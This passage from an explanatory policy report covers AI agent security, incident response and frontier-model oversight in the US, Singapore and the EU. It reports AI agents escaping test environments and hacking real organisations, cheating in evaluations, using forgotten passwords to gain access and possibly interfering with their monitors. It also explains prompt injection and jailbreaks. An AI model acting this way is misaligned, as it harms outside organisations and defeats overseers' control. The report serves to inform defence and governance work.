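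Booth and colleagues therefore ask respondents how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit the damage afterwards. They also propose tracking where an agent's inputs came from. The company could then require Priya's approval only for payment requests that follow a visit to an unfamiliar website.

Limits on access tokens also depend on how well other passwords and software are secured. NIST warns that an agent pursuing a goal may find a forgotten password or exploit a software flaw to gain more access than anyone gave it. This can happen without an attacker, in which case it may be a control incident.

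### The taxonomy, the overlays and the Cyber AI Profile

Three other NIST projects deal with AI security more broadly. NIST released the newest draft, SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. Hamin, who also worked on the overview of responses about agent security, wrote it with four others, including a researcher at UK AISI. The draft builds on an earlier NIST series, AI 100-2, and classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes mitigations and includes a glossary.

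Such a vocabulary helps because attacks that look alike can need different defences. Someone who slips false fares into the data used to train the booking agent's model is poisoning it, and the company needs to check its training data. That check would not stop someone who hides instructions on a web page, because this attack doesn't require access to the training data. The taxonomy sets no requirements, but NIST intends it to inform other standards and practice guides that will need consistent terms.

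The planned control overlays would come closer to requirements. US federal agencies have to protect their systems with controls selected from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of more than 1,000 security and privacy controls. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. For example, the existing "least privilege" control limits users and programs to the access they need for their tasks. An overlay for agents could specify that a booking agent must have its own access token with limited permissions and may not inherit its user's full access.

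NIST proposed the AI overlays in August 2025, with separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents that work together. Once NIST completes them, they may well affect practice more than the concept paper does, because agencies and many of their contractors already have to show how they apply SP 800-53.

The Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596) adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025, took comments until the end of January 2026 and planned to follow it with a fuller public draft. The profile covers protecting AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and defending against attackers who use AI. Protecting a company's booking agent would fall under the first area, and defending against forged emails that a criminal writes with AI would fall under the third. The profile helps a security team set priorities across the three areas, whereas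 the overlays would give it specific controls to put in place.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is voluntary, like the NIST documents, but its main readers are the managers of organisations that deploy agents. It asks them to:

- assess the risks in advance and limit them, for example by restricting the agent's tools and data
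- make humans meaningfully accountable
- use technical controls, test the agent before launch and monitor it afterwards
- give the people who use the agent the information and training to do so responsibly

Priya's company would therefore begin by asking whether booking flights is a suitable job for an agent, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. Booking refundable tickets is a more suitable job than booking non-refundable ones. The company might try the agent in one department before offering it to everyone.

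Under the Singapore framework, organisations remain accountable for what their agents do. They should divide the duties among senior leaders, product teams, security staff and users, and set out in contracts what outside suppliers must do. Humans should approve actions at important points, particularly before an action that is hard to reverse. Organisations should also check that these approvals are more than a formality, because people tend to trust a system that has worked well before. NIST has a similar concern about consent fatigue, but it treats the problem as a flaw in the design of access systems, while Singapore treats it mainly as a matter of training and audit.

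The US identity work would help the company prove which agent made a payment and on whose authority. It would help much less in deciding who is responsible for a bad booking, or whether an agent should be making bookings at all. NIST's general AI framework covers both of those questions, but in terms written before agents were common. Singapore recommends that agents have their own identities but doesn't specify protocols, while the NCCoE paper names six candidate standards and protocols, including OAuth and SPIFFE. The two efforts also differ politically. NIST's stated aims for its initiative include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", while Singapore, with a much smaller domestic market, has more reason to want guidance that works with anyone's technology.

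A company could sensibly use both, but the Singapore framework would be the better one to start with, because even a perfectly authenticated agent can be doing a job it should not have been given.

### Set standards now, or wait?

Standards that come too early can make a weak design permanent. Email's basic protocol, for example, dates from the early 1980s and has no built-in way to verify the sender. Engineers later added several checks, but too many systems already relied on the original design for anyone to replace it, and forged senders are still a problem. An agent protocol with a similar gap could spread faster, since companies can deploy thousands of agents in the time it once took to connect a university to a network.

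The technology does not seem ready. A group within the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains some of the standards NIST wants to use, told the agency that people expect fine-grained control from identity infrastructure that is still maturing. Hushmesh, a company working on an alternative, argued in a comment under NIST's August post that agents working across organisations need a new cryptographic foundation and that extending today's access systems will not be enough. Hushmesh has an interest in that conclusion, but the difficulty of delegation between companies gives its argument some support.

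Waiting to set standards also has drawbacks, and it doesn't prevent lock-in. Developers are already connecting agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. The first version had no standard method of authorisation, and a March 2025 revision added one based on OAuth. Such a quick fix was possible because the protocol was new. If NIST and everyone else had held off for five years, companies would still have settled on some protocol, probably the most convenient one.

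Meanwhile, organisations are giving agents shared passwords and long-lived keys, and someone will later have to find and fix each of these agents. Governments are no further ahead. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

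There is a strong case for setting the basic rules now. An agent should have its own identity and narrow authority that expires, that authority should shrink when another agent receives it, and all of this should be recorded. These rules don't depend on any particular protocol, and security engineers have decades of experience with most of them. It makes more sense to wait before fixing the exact format in which agents at different companies pass authority to each other, because nobody has yet shown a method that works well at scale. NIST's current plan mostly fits this division. It begins inside single organisations, reuses existing standards and will demonstrate them before recommending how to use them. However, buyers may copy the demonstration into their contracts as though it were a finished standard, which would make the weaker parts hard to change.

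## What do governments ask developers to do when an AI agent acts outside its instructions?

An agent can exceed its limits without an attacker's help. In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). CAISSI wrote them with a unit of the National Security Agency (NSA) and with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but companies that deploy such agents may use them too. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes a particular concern with unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Testers often reduce a model's safeguards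 to find out what it can do, so an escape during a test can be worse than one in ordinary use.

### The incidents of 2026

NIST began this work before most of the incidents became public. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides for a NIST workshop on 14 May, traces it to the AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to the government's existing incident response plans.

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Johnson links to news reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies and that a Meta model breached an outside firm during a security test.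 Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. Such a loose estimate suggests the companies were not monitoring their models closely enough to count the escapes.

During one of its own routine cyber evaluations, UK AISI, which tests AI models for the British government, found that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It published an incident report, then an update on 1 October on the security changes it had made and still planned. On 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unsanctioned attack. AISI had also reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

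### What counts as a control incident

The US agencies define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep humans in charge. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of becoming one.

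If an agent being tested on a simulated company network leaves the simulation and copies customer records from a real freight company, that is a control incident. If the developer's network gateway had blocked the agent from leaving, it would have been a near-miss. It would also be a near-miss if an engineer discovered halfway through the test that the simulation had been connected to the internet from the start, even if the agent had never used the connection.

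Much depends on what counts as "significant". AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If every forbidden shortcut counted as a control incident, developers would have too many to investigate properly. But a developer that wants to avoid bad news can decide that very little is significant.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies therefore do not treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident, because the agent is following an attacker's instructions. The same applies to a deliberate backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

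It makes sense to distinguish prompt injections from uninstructed actions because the remedies differ. After a prompt injection, the security team looks for the attacker and closes the route the planted text took. An uninstructed action has no attacker, and its cause may lie in the model's training, vague instructions or a badly built test environment. Other copies of the same model may also be about to do the same thing. A team often can't tell in the first hour which kind of incident it is facing, so it has to contain the agent before it can classify the incident.

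The NSA's press release (2026) describes control incidents more loosely than the guidance does, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. Under that wording, a hijacked agent might count, but an escape that stayed inside the developer's own network might not. The guidance's definition is the better one to use.

An ordinary cybersecurity incident is an event that endangers information or a computer system, or that breaks security rules. The AI system is the *source* of a control incident, whereas the information or computer system is the *target* of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as these invented cases show:

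| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent under test breaks into a freight company on its own initiative | Yes | Yes |
| An agent opens a valve at a waterworks that its operator told it to leave alone | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A criminal directs an agent to break into the freight company | No | Yes |
| Planted text causes a booking agent to leak a traveller's data | No | Yes |

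CISA's 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), reports numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents against federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. These are not control incidents, because the agents did what the attackers wanted.

### Who does what

The agencies group the ten practices into five stages. They address the practices to the developer as a whole, so the right-hand column shows only one way to divide the work in the freight case.

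| Stage | Key practices | Who might act |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Security engineers restrict the agent; managers set severity criteria and run drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Checking and securing the monitors | Monitoring staff notice the traffic to the freight company |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence<br>6. Mitigation and shutdown | The response team preserves the logs and stops the agent |
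| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume | Engineers close the gap; executives decide whether to restart |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Sharing information publicly | A named official contacts the freight company and the authorities, and later publishes an account |

The technical preparations largely follow established security practice. Developers should give an agent only the access its task requires, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and be able to stop it quickly. They should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

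The developer has to do much of the organisational work before anything goes wrong. It should write a policy that matches defined scenarios to responses, automate its enforcement, and rehearse the responses. It should also set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. In the freight case, the freight company's security staff may well be the first to notice the intrusion, and without such a channel their warning could go unread in a customer-service inbox over a weekend.

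The agencies also want developers to work with independent auditors and evaluators. Johnson reports that critics say Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, when they could hire established security firms. A developer could reasonably use both, since an incident-response firm probably knows more about intrusions and METR probably knows more about how models behave.

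Detection is harder because of the amount of data. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, since people can't read everything the models produce. The agencies caution against relying on AI alone. A monitor built on a similar model may have the same blind spots as the agent it monitors, and an agent that can access its monitor may be able to interfere with it. This is presumably why checking and securing the monitors is a separate practice.

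### Evidence and shutdown

To reconstruct the freight incident, investigators would need the agent's instructions, a record of its actions, the network logs and the exact version of the model. Agents do not behave identically each time, so a rerun may not reproduce the incident, and the original record may be the only proof of what happened.

The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, so that an agent can't leave anything behind for its successors, but this can conflict with preserving evidence. If the developer deletes the test machine on schedule, that also deletes the evidence, unless the machine has been sending its logs somewhere the agent can't reach. Stopping the agent can destroy evidence too, such as the contents of the machine's memory. If the agent is still copying the freight company's records, the developer should stop it despite that loss.

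The agencies advise developers to have a shutdown policy that sets out in advance when to take a model or a test offline. Johnson reports that executives should be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and should decide only after staff have told them the risks. This makes it harder for a team under deadline to restart a test on its own after a quick fix. Automatic shutdown still has to work without executive approval, because an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone reaches an executive.

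### Severity scoring and other unfinished work

The agencies ask each developer to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, and they list "Incident Severity Scores" as an area for future work. Some of the practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity. Until there is a common scale, two developers can score the same event differently, and a developer's own score can determine how much of the guidance it follows.

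An existing scale would not solve the problem by itself. The US government's scale for cyber incidents runs from level zero (unconfirmed or insignificant) to level five (an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives), as Matthews explains in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. It ranks incidents by actual or expected consequences. Suppose an agent copies its own model to an unmonitored server inside the developer's company and does nothing else. The event has harmed no one outside the company, so it might rate a zero or a one, even though the developer has lost control of a copy of its model.

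*When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, recommends checking for a few conditions before measuring harm. For example, if a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) have left the developer's control, escalation is immediate. Events that meet none of these conditions are rated on a five-level harm scale. The proposal also covers near-misses that reveal risks relevant to other developers. A domestic scale for control incidents would benefit from both the initial check and the coverage of near-misses.

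The agencies' list of future work also includes red-teaming for critical systems, which means attacking one's own defences to find weaknesses. For now, they advise using AI systems for this only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. A developer can therefore use an AI system to attack a sealed test network, but people should test the controls that a working power station depends on.

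More basic questions are open too. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about its report on the May workshop, lists as future work evidence collection, information sharing, an update of NIST's general incident-response guidelines, and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. AISI's incident illustrates the difficulty of dividing responsibilities. A British agency was running the test and an American company had made the model, and either could have assumed that the other would warn those affected.

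### Deadlines for telling the authorities

The ten practices are voluntary, so they don't oblige developers to notify anyone, but some laws require them to report certain incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, requires reports of "critical safety incidents". The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for those reports.

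| Source | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
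| SB 53 | Any of these, with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including the escape or theft of model weights | 5 days | Same |
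| EU Code | A death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) found the EU Code and US state laws converging on the idea that developers should write and maintain safety policies. They differ more on incident reporting. The freight case would probably not require a report under SB 53, since nobody was hurt and the loss falls far short of a catastrophe. Under the EU Code, it could well count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer would have to report within five days if the AI Act covers the model.

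Neither text is as demanding as *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), which proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering any incident. It defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's prior written case that its system does not threaten national security. That definition would cover many near-misses, including the open internet connection in the earlier example. If the guesses about the summer's escapes are even roughly right, an agency would have had hundreds of reports to read, most of them about events that harmed nobody.

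The victim of an incident may have reporting duties of its own. A 2022 US law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, will require companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The rule implementing it was still pending in late September, according to *US*, a feature in Infosecurity Magazine (Poireault, 2026). If the rule covers the freight company, the company will have 72 hours to report the break-in, while the developer whose agent broke in may have no duty under US law to report anything.

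### Developers and victims

The opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The guidance gives this claim some support, since the agencies wrote the practices to help "the frontier SI industry" and included no equivalent steps for a company that an agent has hacked. NIST's November list of responsibilities to clarify also covers developers, deployers and users, but the freight company is none of these.

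The agencies ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and give them a way to report what they have seen. Most of the remaining practices also protect potential victims, because containing an agent keeps it from hacking others. Although reporting is the final stage, the agencies say developers should consult the practices continuously, so the order of the stages doesn't justify finishing repairs before notifying affected parties.

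The freight company can follow ordinary advice on responding to a break-in, but the developer has most of the facts the company needs: which records the agent copied, where the copies went and whether the agent left itself a way back in. The company might not realise that an AI agent was responsible. Parnes's criticism is therefore strongest on enforcement. The company has no contract with the developer and can't use a voluntary document to compel it to share its logs. It could sue for negligence, but a court would take months or years to decide, and the company needs the logs within hours.

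## How does the US government test frontier models before release?

The US government relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing before release, through two channels. CAISI tests models under agreements with individual companies. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a separate process, led by the NSA, for models that are exceptionally good at hacking.

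### CAISSI's agreements and evaluations

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release since 2024. On 5 May 2026, CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In late June, the White House was pressing Meta to sign, but Meta had not yet done so, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

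Developers often provide the centre with versions of their models that have reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

Most of the results stay private. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. The centre has disclosed more about Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

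In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

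Another test measured indirect prompt injection, in which malicious instructions are planted in material an agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

These models are now long out of date, and the centre's duty to promote US industry gave it a conflict of interest. Because the models were already public, the study provides little evidence about how well pre-release review works. It does show that a government can publish detailed security results without giving attackers much help.

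In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from the company's partnership with CAISSI.

### The procedure in Executive Order 14409

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a procedure that works roughly like this:

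1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model".
2. The government measures the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark.
3. The Director of the NSA decides whether the model is above a classified threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners".
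5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A developer that planned to give it to partners on 1 May could give the government access on 1 April. The order does not limit how long the partners may then have the model before its public release.

The partners' head start is meant to help defenders. An electricity company could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers have an equally good tool. The order separately directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to use covered models.

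The order created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse under the Treasury, with the NSA and CISA involved, because many defenders searching at once may find the same flaws and somebody has to decide which repairs are most urgent. Its job is to coordinate the searches, confirm reported flaws and help distribute the patches. Companies take part voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget, and warns that a central store of sensitive model details and threat data could attract attackers. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that a court could later subpoena what a company has shared.

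Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises "the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This limits what officials can do under that section of the order, but they keep their powers under other laws and used one of those powers ten days later.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company responded by switching off both models for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the ban as the first known use of export controls in this way.

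The directive reportedly came after Amazon reported a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, which raised fears about Chinese access, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), however, says the government offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government's letter gave no details that could be used to check Anthropic's account.

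The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

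Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards in voluntary tests. None of them found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks, though Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would remain possible. A month of testing can't find everything that millions of users will try, so a government also needs a way to act after release. The voluntary scheme didn't provide one, and officials instead used a law designed for other purposes, which cut off access for everyone.

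Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The suspension also made it harder for other developers to refuse a request. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release by 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that such a scheme is voluntary in name only.

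OpenAI had good reason to comply after watching a competitor lose its best products overnight. But it is an inference that OpenAI acted out of fear, since it might have agreed to a 12-day delay anyway. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to a president holding such power without public rules or court review.

### What the agencies delivered

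A White House official said in early August that the framework was complete by the deadline, according to The Next Web. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to the arrangement, Fortune (2026) reports. (It is separate from the White House Accord of September, in which six companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls and audits, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes.)

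The White House did not publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that the White House did not have to "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Most of what outsiders know comes from people whom the government or the companies briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, developers would keep a model in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they would release, which makes the test results more likely to apply to the final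 product but leaves developers less time to fix what the testers find.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is strange if the aim is security. A developer can switch off a closed model but can't recall copies of an open one, so a review before release is the only chance to stop a dangerous open model.

As of mid-October, the framework's text was still secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect UK AISI, which helped test Fable 5 before its launch. Civil society groups have asked in a public letter to see the review process, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.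 The NSA has published neither a list of covered models nor any benchmark results, so it is unclear how many models, if any, have gone through the full procedure.

### Objections to the design

The NSA helps set the threshold and then decides which models are above it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, argues that this leaves no one outside the agency to catch its mistakes. If the NSA wrongly designates a harmless model, the developer loses weeks of sales and the government wastes its testers' time, while a dangerous model that it wrongly clears is released without the extra precautions.

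If the threshold were 60% of the benchmark's tasks and a model scored 62%, one or two faulty tasks could have put it over the threshold, but the developer can't inspect the tasks or check that a competitor faced the same ones. The commentary site Tech Policy Press contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, which involve published criteria, public comment or records that courts and independent experts can eventually review.

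The order doesn't define what qualifies a company as a trusted partner either. Early access to the best model is a commercial advantage, and without published criteria it may go to companies that already have good contacts in government. The Federation of American Scientists cites as a precedent CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which was set up in 2021 without clear membership criteria. The first members were mostly large firms such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and CISA's own advisory committee later told it to clarify how others could join.

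The benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model that is mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through making a nerve agent would not qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it for chemical risks, but only if the developer agreed, and the 30-day review would not apply. A capability score is also a poor guide to whether an agent will exceed its instructions, because two models could be equally good at breaking into networks while only one does so without being told to.

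Finally, developers may decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service lists this as a possible gap, along with overly narrow criteria and too short a review. Liu suggests in his memo that secrecy makes refusal more likely, since companies have less to gain from a test they can't examine. Ropes & Gray expects developers to face pressure to take part once most of the industry has joined. It thinks foreign developers are a harder case, because their own governments may not want them to give unreleased models to an American intelligence agency.

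### The proposed remedies

Liu would keep the final decision with the NSA but give the testing to federally funded research and development centres. These are institutes that universities or nonprofits run for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The agencies would still write the classified benchmark. A centre would run the tests on an isolated network and preserve the logs. For each standard, it would report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is "undetermined", which lets testers admit when the evidence is too weak. The government already splits the work similarly for cloud services, where outside assessors check security and agency officials decide whether to accept the risk.

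The memo estimates that perhaps 15 to 30 evaluations a year would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. Once the system was running, each evaluation would cost between about $0.7 million and $3.3 million. These figures are rough, and the memo says the Defense Department would need to make a formal estimate.

These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, but they depend on the government. Agencies that carry out the order sponsor all four centres the memo names, so the centres would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA's parent department. The memo acknowledges that they are not perfectly insulated. It rejects CAISSI for the job partly because CAISSI's small budget might not allow enough evaluations within 30 days. But CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations in roughly two years, about the rate the memo proposes, although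 some may have been less thorough. More money for CAISSI might achieve much of the same result.

For trusted partners, Liu wants NIST to publish criteria after public comment. An applicant might have to show that it:

- does important work in a critical sector and has a specific use for the model
- can keep the model secure
- would bring a public benefit in proportion to its commercial advantage
- logs its use and accepts responsibility for it

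Drafting these would cost about $2.5 million. This reform is easier to justify than the other because it would reveal nothing about the benchmark. Neither reform would extend testing to chemical or biological risks, or stop a developer from declining to be tested.

### The case for secrecy and speed

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. If its tasks became public, they could end up in a model's training data, and a high score might then reflect memorization more than skill. The tasks could also reveal software weaknesses that the NSA knows about and others don't. A public threshold would let a developer tune a model to score just below it.

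The reasons for keeping test questions secret apply less strongly to the framework. Without revealing any questions, officials could tell companies how to submit a model, how long the review lasts and how to appeal. They could also publish the number of models they review and the kinds of skills they measure, much as CAISI did with its results for DeepSeek.

Trump's main concern was speed. He refused to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May because he feared that it would help China catch up, according to THE Journal's *White House Issues New AI Security Framework* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the draft had a 90-day window, which the final order cut to 30 days. Delay also weakens security, since defenders outside the trusted group have to wait for a tool that could help them. But a review that found the problem with Fable 5 a month earlier would have been less disruptive than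 the suspension, which kept paying customers from a released product for 19 days.

The James Madison Institute warns that any compulsory checkpoint will eventually become a political tool for whoever controls it. It prefers that developers share models with CAISSI for a few weeks before release, under existing law. The arrangement for Fable 5 was roughly the same, and it did not prevent political intervention.

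### Bills that would make testing mandatory

The commentary site Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a general licensing scheme by order without authority from an existing statute or a new one. Members of Congress have proposed several bills:

| Proposal | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Energy Department testing of advanced AI | Introduced, not passed |
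| AI Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356 (2025) | Evaluation of certain AI models before deployment | Introduced, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Ongoing assessment by licensed outside verifiers, and incident reports | Introduced, not passed |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Rules on transparency, assessment and security testing | Discussion draft |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest to requiring government testing of frontier models. Biometric Update reported that it would also have the Energy Department draw up options for government oversight, including possible nationalisation, if tests suggested that artificial superintelligence was likely.

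Under the FRONTIER Act, federally licensed private organisations would judge whether a very large developer's safety policies and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Their review would be broader than a test of one model, but it need not include a government test before each release. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

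In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state AI laws.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. The new majority may be more willing to regulate, but Trump can veto what it passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

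One new proposal from 17 November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would place federal examiners inside the leading companies while they build their models. Agencies would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biology laboratories, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as well as cyberattacks.

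## What do the European Union, Britain, China and the international standards bodies ask of frontier developers?

The European Union already has the kind of binding rules for frontier developers that Congress is still debating. Britain relies on a testing institute without legal powers, and China relies on a state framework that officials are gradually turning into standards. The international standards bodies have published a standard for how companies manage AI, and companies that meet it can be certified.

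### Who the EU rules cover

The AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models "with systemic risk". A provider is a company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models, could seriously affect health, safety, rights or society across the EU, and can spread through the many products that use a model.

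Regulators can't observe that directly, so the Act uses computing power as a proxy. It presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common estimate for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

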